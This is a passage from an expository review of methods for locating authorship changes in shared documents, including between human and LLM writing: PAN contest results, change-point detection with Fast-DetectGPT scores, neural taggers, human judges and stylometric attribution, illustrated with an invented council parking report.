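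Schmidt and colleagues also gave the task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an LLM from early 2025, without training it on any examples. It scored 0.856, 0.818 and 0.661, nearly matching the best entry on the medium documents. Desai and colleagues found that newer Claude models can often name an author from a single text, so a current one would probably do better.

The best scores were close to those of 2024, even though a sentence gives a program less text to analyze than a paragraph. The comparison is rough, however, because macro F1 depends on how common boundaries are, and they were much rarer in 2025. The scores for constant answers imply that in 2024 about 87% of paragraph breaks in the easy documents were boundaries, as were about half of those in the medium and hard documents.

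The rarity of boundaries may also help explain why the number of authors mattered. On the hard documents of 2025, most systems did steadily better as the number rose from two to four. The program that finds 70% of boundaries and wrongly flags 5% of other places would show the same pattern on documents of thirteen sentences in which each author writes one segment. With two authors, one of the twelve places is a boundary and the program would score about 0.79. With four authors, three are boundaries and it would score about 0.84, though it is no better at recognising style. On the medium documents, most systems did best with three authors and worse with four. Having more authors also makes segments shorter, which may have outweighed the gain there. Zangerle and colleagues did not test either explanation.

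### Reply words and standard notices

Controlling for topic did not remove every false cue. Reddit users reply to one another, and the first word of a comment often shows that it is a reply. Sung and colleagues print sample documents in which a new author begins with "Exactly", "Yeah" or "Ah". A program can learn to place a boundary before such words without comparing styles. Another sample, about the football World Cup, contains a better clue, because one of its two authors writes "football" and the other "soccer".

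Schmidt and colleagues found more oddities in the 15,300 training and tuning documents. Half of the sentences have 15 words or fewer, and hundreds contain only punctuation. More than 10% are exact duplicates. "In general, be courteous to others" appears 3,296 times because it is part of the politics forum moderators' standard notice. A program that memorises the notice can mark a boundary where the notice ends. A one-word reply such as "Yup" could come from almost anyone, so the program has to rely on the surrounding sentences.

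Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies mainly on the order and distribution of sentences in a document, which may not carry over to other texts. They suggest that future contests could randomise the order of sentences to test whether a program recognises style.

### Fan fiction in 2026

For 2026, PAN replaced Reddit with fan fiction, stories that reuse characters and settings from existing works. Bevendorff and colleagues chose it because it offers longer excerpts on a single subject. PAN's *Shared Tasks* (2026) lists three teams due to present their entries at the CLEF conference in Jena on 24 September 2026. One combined several language models with a BiLSTM, another trained its representations to ignore content, and the third gave DeBERTa information about sentence length.

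Sung and colleagues ran their own system and the two best DeBERTa methods from 2025 on the new documents. Their results show that the medium and hard levels have become much harder.

| System | 2025 medium | 2025 hard | 2026 medium | 2026 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wqd's method | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
| xxsu-team's method | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.550 | 0.489 |
| Mistral, with several sentences of context | 0.845 | 0.772 | 0.707 | 0.743 |
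| Mistral and DeBERTa combined, with the same context | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

On the easy fan fiction, wqd's method and the combined system both scored 1.000. The 2025 figures come from the contest's test documents, while the 2026 figures come from the tuning documents, which Sung and colleagues also used to set the threshold and choose the best version of each model. The 2026 scores are therefore likely to be slightly too high, and they are not contest results, since PAN ranks entries on separate test documents.

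Scores fell even though the 2026 training set has roughly ten times as many sentences, which average 27 to 30 words instead of 18 to 20. Sung and colleagues suspect that systems had done well on Reddit by learning reply words, which stories don't have. On the hard documents, xxsu-team's method fell from 0.827 to 0.489, which fits that suspicion. A simple baseline scored 0.442 on the same documents.

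The medium documents were harder than the hard ones, which Sung and colleagues found surprising. The reason may be that boundaries are rarer in the medium documents. On the 2025 data, their baseline's scores match those of always answering "no change". If the baseline did the same in 2026, its scores imply that only about 4% of the places in the medium documents are boundaries, compared with about 21% in the hard ones. The program that finds 70% of boundaries and wrongly flags 5% of other places would then score about 0.73 on the medium documents, close to the best result of 0.718. The rarity of boundaries would account for most of the drop at the medium level, but not for the drop at the hard level, where boundaries would be slightly more common than in 2025.

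Sung and colleagues' Mistral classifier did only slightly better when given several sentences from each side instead of one. Its score rose from 0.682 to 0.707 on the medium fan fiction and from 0.740 to 0.743 on the hard fan fiction. Combining Mistral with DeBERTa helped more on the hard documents, probably because the two models pick up different features.

### Why colleagues are harder to separate than strangers

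PAN's documents are collages. Neither the Reddit users nor the fan fiction writers set out to write a text together. In the fan fiction samples, even sentences by the same author seem to be out of order. In one, a character chooses a memorial tree just before he and a friend discover the scheme that offers it. Shuffling sentences makes it harder for a program to exploit the plot, but it also makes the samples unlike real reports.

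Colleagues try to make a shared document read as if one person wrote it. Joel reads Marta's background section before he starts, and picks up her terms and her way of writing dates. Marta then edits the whole draft, changing "loads" and "we'd", two of the clearest signs that Joel wrote the second half. Some sentences end up with two authors, a case that PAN excludes. Sung and colleagues list as a limitation of current datasets that they do not represent authors who aim for cohesive prose with smooth transitions.

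The genre of a report may add to the difficulty. Sung and colleagues assembled further documents from five genres, in which two to four authors each wrote one segment. DeBERTa scored 0.913 on posts from a science and technology forum but only 0.609 on instructions, where the format and vocabulary are highly standardised. Mistral scored 0.686 on instructions, or 0.694 with more context. A council report, with its set headings and official phrases, is probably closer to instructions than to forum posts.

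One person can also write in several styles. If Marta copies the wording of a safety regulation into her section, or switches from narrative to a list of dates, a program may report a new author. Such errors matter more in a real report than in a contest, because the report may have very few boundaries. Suppose Marta wrote the first half and Joel the second. The manager runs the program that finds 70% of boundaries and wrongly flags 5% of other places. There is one real boundary and 38 other places, so on average the program will report 0.7 real boundaries and 1.9 false ones. Nearly three out of four boundaries it reports will be false, even though it would have tied for first place on the hard documents in 2025.

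The parking report has one advantage over the Reddit documents, half of which contain about twelve sentences or fewer by up to four authors. If Marta and Joel each wrote twenty sentences in a row, a program could compare two long passages instead of a few short replies.

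## Finding where human writing gives way to AI writing

Suppose the LLM now adds its ten-sentence conclusion to the thirty sentences Marta and Joel wrote for the parking report. In one respect, this boundary is easier to find than the one between Marta and Joel. A program that looks for a change of human author can only compare parts of the document with one another, but one that looks for AI writing can also compare each part with what a language model would probably have written. It can therefore tell which side of the boundary the LLM wrote. However, detectors work best on long texts, and the pieces of a mixed document are short.

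### Scoring each sentence separately

The simplest method runs a detector on every sentence and reports a boundary wherever the label changes between human and AI. Most of the experiments below use Fast-DetectGPT, or a detector built on it, for this step. Fast-DetectGPT compares the log-probability of each word with the average for the words a model might have chosen, then adds up the differences. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, divide that total by the number of tokens, $n$, and allow one language model to compute the log-probabilities while another proposes the alternative words.

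Suppose only three words are possible at one point in a text, and both models give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and their average, weighted by the probabilities, is −1.03. Choosing the most likely word adds 0.34 to the sum, and choosing the least likely subtracts 0.58. Text drawn at random from these probabilities averages zero in the long run, while text with many unlikely words averages below zero.

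Dividing by $n$ puts short and long passages on the same scale but does not make their scores equally reliable, because chance variation in word choice averages out over a long passage. If every token adds the same amount of chance variation, the score of a five-token sentence is twice as noisy as that of a twenty-token sentence. Li and colleagues ran four detectors on passages of different lengths and found that accuracy generally rose with length, whether or not the detector had learned from labelled examples.

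This example uses eight invented sentences from the parking report. Marta wrote sentences 1 to 4, and the LLM wrote sentences 5 to 8. Sentence 3 is "It rained on Tuesday." The scale of the scores is arbitrary.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

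With a threshold of 1, the program labels sentences 3 and 5 to 8 as AI writing and reports three boundaries instead of one. With a threshold of 1.5, it flags only sentence 3, a short and predictable sentence that Marta wrote. No threshold gives the right answer, because that sentence has the highest score in the text. Even when a good threshold exists, it is hard to know in advance, and Li and colleagues warn that the choice can greatly change the results.

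A sentence's neighbours can be better evidence of who wrote it than the sentence itself. *SenFlow* (2026), a detection method for mixed documents, relies on the observation that AI sentences tend to come in blocks, so a sentence that scores as AI but sits among human ones is less likely to be AI than its score suggests. Scoring single tokens would be even less reliable. Lu and colleagues reject treating each token as a tiny document because this discards the information in the surrounding text.

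### Looking for a shift in the scores

Li and colleagues treat the sentence scores as a time series, like hourly readings from a thermometer, and look for the points where the average level shifts. Statisticians call this change-point detection, and other researchers use it to find passages with a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that some models put into their text. The basic tool is the CUSUM statistic. For a stretch of text from sentence $s$ to sentence $e$, with scores $Y_s, \dots, Y_e$, it measures the case for a boundary after sentence $t$:

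$$C_{s,e}(t) = \sqrt{\frac{(t-s+1)(e-t)}{e-s+1}}\;\left|\bar{Y}_{s:t} - \bar{Y}_{(t+1):e}\right|$$

The part between the vertical bars is the gap between the average score before the cut and the average score after it. The square root gives more weight to cuts with many sentences on both sides, because an average of one or two scores is unreliable. In an eight-sentence text, the square root is 1.41 for a cut in the middle and 0.94 for a cut next to either end.

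This version gives every sentence the same influence. The weighted version gives sentence $i$ a weight $w_i$, replaces both averages with weighted averages, and replaces the counts of sentences with total weights:

$$W_{s,e}(t) = \sqrt{\frac{S_{\text{before}}\, S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}} + S_{\text{after}}}}\;\left|\bar{Y}^{\,w}_{s:t} - \bar{Y}^{\,w}_{(t+1):e}\right|$$

Here $S_{\text{before}}$ and $S_{\text{after}}$ are the total weights on the two sides of the cut. The ideal weight is one divided by the variance of the sentence's score. Li and colleagues estimate that variance from the language model's own probabilities, or simply use the number of tokens or its square. For the eight sentences, with the number of tokens as the weight, the two versions give these values:

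| Cut after sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.95 | **1.45** | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Weighted by length | 3.62 | 5.59 | 4.10 | **5.99** | 4.54 | 3.33 | 2.16 |

The unweighted statistic puts the boundary after sentence 2, because the score of 2.4 makes everything from sentence 3 onwards look like AI writing. This would wrongly attribute Marta's sentences 3 and 4 to the LLM. With weights, sentence 3 counts a quarter as much as its neighbours, and the peak moves to the true boundary after sentence 4. The margin is small, at 5.99 against 5.59, but squaring the lengths widens it to 29.6 against 23.8.

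A real document may have several boundaries or none, so the program has to search. Li and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm called narrowest-over-threshold:

1. Draw many random intervals within the text.
2. In each interval, compute the statistic for every possible cut and note the highest value.
3. Keep the intervals whose highest value exceeds a threshold $r$. If there are none, stop.
4. Take the narrowest of these intervals and place a boundary at its peak.
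5. Repeat the process on the text before the boundary and on the text after it.

Narrow intervals are preferable because a wide one may contain two boundaries that partly cancel each other. Suppose a text has ten human sentences that each score 0, then ten AI sentences that each score 1, then ten more human sentences that each score 0. Over the whole text, a cut after sentence 10 compares 0 with an average of 0.5, and the unweighted statistic is 1.29. Over the first twenty sentences, the same cut compares 0 with 1, and the statistic is 2.24.

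After finding the boundaries, the program runs the detector again on each complete segment and sorts the segments into two groups by score. It labels the group with the higher average score as AI and the other as human. This removes the need for a threshold between human and AI scores, but it also means that the program labels some of the text as AI whenever it reports a boundary. If Marta's sentences score a little higher than Joel's and the program puts a boundary between them, it will label Marta's half as AI even though no LLM was involved. The program judges the document as a whole only when it finds no boundary.

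Li and colleagues also describe a more thorough version that runs the detector on the full text on either side of each candidate cut, instead of averaging sentence scores. This scores each sentence in context, but it needs far more computation because the detector must score many overlapping pieces of the document. If earlier sentences did not affect how predictable a word is, the two versions would give the same answer for some common types of detector.

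### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that the weighted method is "minimax optimal". The theorem assumes that all human sentences have one expected score and all AI sentences another, and that each segment is entirely human or entirely AI. If the segments are also long enough, given the gap between the two expected scores, the method very probably finds the right number of boundaries and places each close to its true position. The possible error depends on the square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the error up to four times as large. When the noise in a score shrinks in proportion to sentence length, the theorem limits the number of misassigned tokens, regardless of how many sentences they form.

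The corresponding guarantee for the unweighted method depends on the noisiest sentence in the document, so one sentence like "It rained on Tuesday" can weaken the guarantee for every boundary. Li and colleagues also prove that any method using the same scores will, on some documents, make errors about as large as the weighted method's guarantee allows. "Optimal" here means that no such method can have a much better worst case.

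The proof assumes a fixed detector, so a better detector could widen the gap and beat the limit. The proof also leaves an unknown constant in front of the error, so nobody can use it to calculate whether a boundary in the parking report is correct to within, say, two sentences. The threshold $r$ contains a similar constant that the user must choose. The theorem covers the positions of the boundaries but not the human and AI labels that the program adds afterwards. Its basic version assumes that the scores are independent and their variances known. An extension lets neighbouring scores depend on each other and the variances be rough estimates, but it needs longer segments and gives larger errors.

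For a report by two colleagues, the hardest assumption to accept is that all human sentences have the same expected score. Joel's informal sentences may well have a different average score from Marta's formal ones. If so, the shift between them is a real change point, even though a person wrote the text on both sides.

### WindowDiff and the value of saying nothing

Counting exact hits would treat a boundary that is one sentence off in the same way as one that is twenty sentences off. Researchers therefore often use WindowDiff, a measure that Lev Pevzner and Marti Hearst proposed in 2002 for dividing texts by topic. It slides a window along the text and checks, at each position, whether the window contains the right number of boundaries:

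$$\text{WD} = \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=1}^{N-k} \mathbf{1}\left[\,b(i,i+k) \neq \hat{b}(i,i+k)\,\right]$$

$N$ is the number of sentences, and $b(i,i+k)$ and $\hat{b}(i,i+k)$ are the numbers of true and reported boundaries between sentences $i$ and $i+k$. The window length $k$ is normally half the average length of a true segment. Lower scores are better, and a perfect answer scores 0.

In the eight-sentence example, $k$ is 2 and the window has six positions. The unweighted method's boundary after sentence 2 makes four of them wrong, for a score of 0.67. Sentence scoring with a threshold of 1 reports three boundaries and scores 0.50. A program that reports no boundaries scores 0.33, better than either. WindowDiff penalises a misplaced boundary twice, once where it should be and once where the program put it, so reporting no boundaries scores relatively well on texts that have few.

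To test their method, Li and colleagues took 100 human documents from each of three collections: WikiQA (Wikipedia passages), News and Story. Models including GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 rewrote one part of each document, leaving a single boundary between human and AI text at a random place. The detector was AdaDetectGPT, a trained version of Fast-DetectGPT. The last column gives results on CoAuthor, the collection of texts that people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3.

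| Method | WikiQA | News | Story | CoAuthor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking an LLM | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Scoring each sentence | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Majority vote over neighbouring sentences | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| TextTiling, which looks for changes of topic | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Change points, unweighted | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Change points, weighted | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

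On the three collections whose texts each have one boundary, TextTiling undercounted by 1.00 boundaries on average, so it almost never reported one. Its scores of about 0.3 are therefore roughly what a program would get by reporting no boundaries. Compared with that baseline, the weighted method is clearly useful on WikiQA and News but hardly at all on Story, where it reported an average of 3.6 boundaries instead of one and sentence scoring reported about 13.5. On News, the simple majority vote did as well as the change-point methods.

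Weighting by length made almost no difference on these texts. It helped in a separate test where the program worked with paragraphs instead of sentences, and it helped more as the paragraphs varied more in length, up to a range of one to eight sentences. The theory predicts this, because equal weights are already right when all the pieces have similar lengths.

The CoAuthor experiment labels each sentence as written by the person, by GPT-3 or by both. The change-point methods had the best (lowest) WindowDiff scores, ahead of SegFormer (0.39), a neural network trained on CoAuthor. The change-point methods reported between two and three boundaries too few per text, while sentence scoring reported nearly twelve too many. WindowDiff scores depend on the number of boundaries, so 0.36 on CoAuthor is not necessarily worse than 0.28 on Story.

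Li and colleagues also tested stories with up to eight boundaries, but some of those scores are above 1, which is impossible under the standard formula. The scores probably measure how far off the number of boundaries in each window is, and they are not comparable with the table. In this test, the weighted method scored between 0.26 and 0.33 on text by Claude 4.5 and between 0.39 and 0.44 on text by GPT-5-mini, so the LLM mattered more than the number of boundaries.

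### Training a network to label every word

A supervised tagger is a neural network that reads the whole text and labels each token human or AI, so it needs no separate search for boundaries. It is trained on texts with known boundaries, usually mixtures of human and AI writing made for the purpose.

*DAMASHA* provides its tagger with 95,859 mixed texts and six altered copies of each, containing misspellings, invisible characters and similar disruptions. The best version combines two neural language models with five measurements of the writing around each word: its predictability, parts of speech, punctuation, variety of vocabulary and readability. A final layer labels the whole sequence together and has learned how often authorship switches, so it can change the label of an isolated doubtful word.

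This tagger labelled 98.28% of tokens correctly but did much worse at recovering whole AI passages. *DAMASHA* measures the overlap between a true passage and a reported one by dividing the number of tokens they share by the number that either covers. The tagger matched 45.7% of the AI passages when the required overlap was only 0.3, and 37.2% when it was 0.9.

These figures can all be true at once. Suppose an AI passage has 100 tokens and the tagger labels three of them human, at regular intervals. It gets 97% of the tokens right but reports four passages of about 24 tokens each, none of which overlaps the real one by 0.3. The tagger can also miss a short AI passage completely with little effect on token accuracy. *DAMASHA* does not establish which kind of mistake was more common. The passage score is the relevant one for anyone who has to identify a specific passage as written by an LLM.

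The tagger still beat the other methods in the same test, especially under the strict rule. Fast-DetectGPT, which scored one stretch of text at a time, matched 25.9% of passages at an overlap of 0.3 and 1.5% at 0.9. The tagger also worked fairly well on text from models left out of its training. When GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 was left out, the share of passages it matched at the looser setting fell to between 40% and 44%. All three are now old models, and they may differ less from one another than from an LLM from late 2026.

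### Deciding how many boundaries there are

Change-point methods need some rule for the number of boundaries, and the threshold $r$ is a crude one. Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LA-CPD*, replace it by comparing complete ways of dividing up the document. They first trained a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, on pairs of human and LLM sentences so that its Fast-DetectGPT scores would separate the two more clearly. Their method then gives each possible set of cuts a cost:

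$$J = \beta \sum_{\text{segments}} V \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\text{cuts}} E$$

$V$ measures how much the scores vary within a segment. $E$ is the square of the weighted CUSUM statistic, computed from at most six sentences on each side of a cut. It is large when the scores shift and stay shifted, and small when only one sentence's score differs from those around it. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between $V$ and $E$, and long sentences count for more in both.

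For each number of boundaries from zero to three, the program finds the division with the least variation within segments. Since extra boundaries usually reduce this variation, it then adds a penalty for each one, based on the Akaike information criterion, a standard formula for weighing a model's fit against its complexity. It keeps the division with the lowest total.

Yang and colleagues tested this on stories and news articles that GPT-5.5 had partly written, along with some that people had written without AI. Every method in the table used the same sentence scores.

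| Method | Sentences correct | Sentences correct in human-only texts | F1 for AI passages | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each sentence | 0.598 | 0.404 | 0.086 | 0.874 |
| Weighted change points with a threshold | 0.744 | 0.872 | 0.480 | 0.248 |
| Weighted change points with a penalty | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.552 | 0.270 |
| LA-CPD | 0.796 | 0.907 | 0.600 | 0.231 |
| LA-CPD, given the true number of boundaries | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.736 | 0.186 |

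Sentence scoring mislabelled about 60% of the sentences in texts with no AI writing. LA-CPD mislabelled about 9%, far fewer but still too many to support an accusation. Another method in the test, PaLD, labelled 71.3% of sentences correctly while finding almost none of the AI passages, so a program that labels nearly every sentence human would come within about eight points of LA-CPD's overall accuracy.

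The last row shows how much of the error comes from miscounting boundaries. Telling the program the true number raised F1 from 0.600 to 0.736. The score on human-only texts in that row is perfect because LA-CPD labels any document without a boundary as entirely human. It would give the same label to a document written entirely by an LLM. The test set contained no such documents, so this rule didn't lower the score, but a user would have to run an ordinary document detector first. The limit of three boundaries also rules out texts like those in CoAuthor, where authorship can switch twenty times.

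The windowed evidence $E$ contributed most to performance. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.715, below that of the older weighted method. Removing the length weighting lowered F1 to 0.516 but slightly improved WindowDiff. LA-CPD's advantage over the other methods became inconsistent when the LLM, genre and type of document all differed from the training data. This suggests that the sentence scores are the weak point and that a better search can only partly make up for them.

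### Finding a boundary and labelling its two sides

In *C-HAT-Bench*, much the same team (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested boundary-finding in Chinese. They had six LLMs replace parts of human texts from five fields, including news, law and literature. The LLMs wrote 15 to 35% or 50 to 75% of the characters, either in a single passage at the end or in two to four scattered passages. The team then trained a tagger and the weighted change-point method on part of this collection and tested them on the rest. They counted a reported boundary as correct if it was within one sentence of a real one.

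| AI writing | Method | Real boundaries | Reported boundaries | Boundary F1 | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–35%, one passage | Change points | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.168 | 0.428 |
| | Tagger | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.386 |
| 15–35%, scattered | Change points | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.380 | 0.381 |
| | Tagger | 4.9 | 1.7 | 0.373 | 0.309 |
| 50–75%, one passage | Change points | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.171 | 0.451 |
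| | Tagger | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.341 | 0.336 |
| 50–75%, scattered | Change points | 5.6 | 3.7 | 0.412 | 0.355 |
| | Tagger | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.464 | 0.303 |

The change-point method reported about four boundaries in every kind of text, whether the text had one boundary or more than five. It therefore looked best where the real number was close to four. Counting a guess as correct when it falls within one sentence of a real boundary also helps a method that guesses often. In a text of twenty sentences, four well-spaced guesses cover twelve of the nineteen possible boundary positions.

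The change-point method could find boundaries more accurately while labelling the sentences between them less accurately. Yang and colleagues measured the sentence labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the truth and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the texts with the most AI writing, scattering the passages raised the method's boundary F1 from 0.171 to 0.412 but lowered its kappa from 0.166 to 0.051, so its labels were little better than chance. One reason is that the method finds the boundaries first and labels the segments afterwards. If it misses one of two neighbouring boundaries, it merges a human passage with an AI one, and any single label it gives them is partly wrong.

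The tagger had the opposite pattern, with a kappa of 0.238 on the scattered passages and 0.005 on the single long one, although its boundary F1 on the single passage was a respectable 0.341. These results are odd for a network that labels tokens directly, and Yang and colleagues do not explain them.

The parking report, whose last quarter is an LLM-written conclusion, belongs in the first row of the table, which is the worst case for both methods. The tagger reported no boundary in 70.9% of such texts, and the boundaries it did report were nearly always in the wrong place. The change-point method usually reported several false boundaries. A manager who used the tagger would probably conclude that Marta and Joel wrote the whole report, while one who used the change-point method might suspect them of pasting in AI text throughout.

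The tagger still scores better on WindowDiff here (0.386 against 0.428, where lower is better), although it found almost no boundaries. Averaged over all four kinds of text, the tagger and the change-point method are almost level on boundary F1 (0.287 and 0.277) and on kappa (0.106 and 0.110). These averages don't show that the tagger reports too few boundaries and the change-point method too many.

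### People and LLMs as boundary finders

Researchers gave this task to people before they had good programs for it. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) presents a website, Real or Fake Text, that makes the task a game. The player reads a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. A person wrote the opening sentence, but a language model may take over at some later point and write the rest. After each sentence, the player says whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the round ends when the player first answers "machine". Picking the first machine-written sentence earns five points, with one point less for each sentence of delay. A player who attributes a human sentence to a machine gets no points.

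For *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), the same researchers recruited students from an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania and kept 21,646 of their answers. The passages were news articles, stories, recipes and presidential speeches, and GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, wrote most of the continuations. The students found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 10% and 1.31 points for guessing.

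As a check, some rounds switched to an unrelated news article instead of machine text. Dugan and colleagues expected these rounds to be easy, but the students averaged only 2.75 points out of five. Part of the difficulty evidently came from the game itself, because readers who see one sentence at a time have to decide whether a strange sentence comes from a new author or is just a turn in the story.

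Some players were much better than others, and the best tended to agree with one another. One group of students had a detailed guide to the mistakes language models make, and their course credit depended on their score. They improved with practice, while a group with basic instructions and fixed credit did not. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the guide from that of the reward, although having read the guide predicted a high score better than any other answer in the exit survey. Recipes were slightly easier than stories and news, because players could catch contradictions such as an instruction to add cream when the ingredients included none. GPT-2 made such mistakes often and current LLMs rarely do, so the 23.4% is weak evidence of how well readers would do today.

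Asking an LLM to find the boundary also did badly in Li and colleagues' experiments, scoring 0.49 on WikiQA and 0.59 on Story, both worse than giving no answer. They asked the same model that had written the AI part, such as GPT-5-mini or Claude 4.5, which date from 2025. Since then, LLMs have become much better at recognising AI writing. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same plain instructions and 860 documents, and measured how well each could tell whether a person or an AI had written the prose. Average accuracy was 55% for GPT-4o (2024) and 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025), while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Current models seem likely to place boundaries better than their predecessors too.

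Those results are for whole documents, however, which average 751 words across the full collection. The model is told to estimate the share of the prose that an AI wrote, from 0 to 1, and to quote passages that support its judgement. An answer of 0.25 for the parking report would be correct even if the model did not know that the LLM wrote the conclusion. The quotations might point to the conclusion, but accuracy on the overall share does not measure whether they do.

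*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (June 2026) comes closer. It contains nine versions of each document, from a human draft to one that an LLM has edited eight times. It scores LLMs and ordinary detectors on whole documents, single sentences, and tokens or short spans, so it can show whether they locate the AI's contribution as well as detect it. But locating accumulated edits to a human draft is a different problem from finding the start of a conclusion that an LLM wrote alone.

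## Naming the person or model behind each passage

A program can detect a change of writer after sentence 18 of the parking report, but that doesn't show that the new writer is Joel. To name the writer, the manager needs evidence from outside the report, such as other writing by Joel or, for the conclusion, samples of an LLM's output or access to its probabilities. Most research on this step uses texts by a single author. Passages in a shared report are usually shorter, and other people may have edited them.

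### Comparing a passage with known writing

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect writing that certainly comes from each candidate.
2. Measure the style of that writing to build a profile of each candidate.
3. Take the same measurements in the disputed passage.
4. Calculate the distance between the passage and each profile.
5. Name the nearest candidate, or answer "none of these" if even the nearest is too far away.

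Function words are the classic measurement, because people use them whatever the subject. In 1963 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted 70 of them to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton wrote twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist Papers*, as *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) recounts. A common way to turn such counts into a distance is Delta, which John Burrows proposed in 2002:

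$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(\text{passage}) - z_i(\text{candidate}) \right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of words counted, and $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the rate of word $i$ lies above or below its average in a reference collection. Suppose the manager has old reports by Marta and Joel and counts only three words. (A real analysis would use many more.)

| | "the" | "of" | "but" | Distance from Marta | Distance from Joel |
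|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's profile | 1.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | | |
| Joel's profile | −1.0 | −1.2 | 1.5 | | |
| Passage after sentence 18 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.83 | **0.47** |
| Passage by an outside consultant | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | **1.07** | 1.37 |

The passage after sentence 18 is much closer to Joel's profile. For the consultant's passage, a closed-set method chooses Marta because her profile is the closer of two poor matches. An open-set method with a distance limit of 1.0 returns "none of these". The manager could choose the limit by holding out some of Marta's and Joel's reports and measuring how far each is from its writer's profile.

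The profiles are less reliable when other people wrote or edited the texts used to make them. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) argues that political analysis should account for the staff who draft speeches, laws and court decisions. A profile made from a minister's speeches may describe a speechwriter instead, and if Marta edited Joel's old reports, his profile partly describes her writing.

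### Passage length and the number of candidates

Short passages make the measurements unreliable. Suppose "but" appears 5 times per 1,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of 2. In a 400-word passage, one extra "but" raises the rate by 2.5 per 1,000 words, or 1.25 standard deviations, which is enough to change the result in the table. In a 5,000-word text, it raises the rate by only 0.1 standard deviations.

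These methods work best with long passages, as rolling stylometry shows. *Who could be behind QAnon?* (2023) describes how the method cuts a text into overlapping windows, for example from word 1 to word 1,001 and from word 2 to word 1,002, and attributes each window to a candidate. A change in attribution probably marks a change of author, so the method finds boundaries and names together. Scholars have used it to examine Ford Madox Ford's part in his collaborations with Joseph Conrad, and to find where a second poet took over the medieval Dutch romance *Walewein*. At twenty words a sentence, the whole parking report has about 800 words, too few to fill one such window.

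The longer the list of candidates, the more likely a wrong one is to match the passage best by chance. Suppose each wrong candidate has a 1% chance of looking closer to the passage than the true author does, independently of the others. The method is then wrong 1% of the time with two candidates and $1 - 0.99^{99}$, or about 63%, of the time with a hundred. The standard test in the field nevertheless uses a small, closed set of candidates. PAN's *Authorship Clustering 2017* notes that some people consider this "an unreasonably easy task".

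A list of candidates makes it easier to identify a text's author, even when the list has thousands of names. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the same 2,000 ICML 2020 reviews with and without the conference's published list of 3,672 reviewers. The list raised accuracy from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had opted out of it, so it included the right name for only 84.1% of the reviews, and the model identified about 90% of those reviewers. The model was told to choose from the list, so for the other 15.9% it could follow the instruction only by naming someone who hadn't written the review.

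A method can also give no name when its confidence is low. On recent public texts, without a list of candidates, Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. A user who accepted only these answers would get about 22 right names and 3 wrong ones from 100 texts, and no name for the other 75.

### Documents by several people

Wikis record who changed what, so they are a good source of real collaborative writing. *Stylometric Authorship Attribution of Collaborative Documents* (Dauber, Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2017) used Wookieepedia, a *Star Wars* wiki with 359,685 revisions of 29,046 articles by more than 20,000 authors. The experiments required 5,000 words of solo writing from each author, split into 500-word samples, and only 75 authors had written that much alone.

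They wanted to name all the authors of a whole document, and they distinguished five situations by the writing available for comparison.

| Known writing | Example for the parking report | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Solo texts by every suspect | Reports by Marta alone and by Joel alone | Lower |
| Solo texts by some suspects | Reports by Marta alone | Lower |
| Joint texts by every suspected group | Earlier reports by Marta and Joel together, and by other pairs | High |
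| Joint texts by some of the suspected groups | Earlier reports by several pairs, possibly not Marta and Joel | Lower |
| Joint texts by the suspects, but never in the right combination | Marta with a third colleague, Joel with a fourth | Lower |

One of the methods they tried, label powerset, helps explain why the third situation is easier. It treats each combination of authors as one author, so "Marta and Joel" gets its own profile. *Who could be behind QAnon?* observes, citing earlier research, that when people work on the same passages, the result can be a new style that matches neither of them. A profile of their joint work can capture that style, which their solo profiles can miss. But attributing a text to "Marta and Joel" doesn't identify who wrote the section on the bicycle counts.

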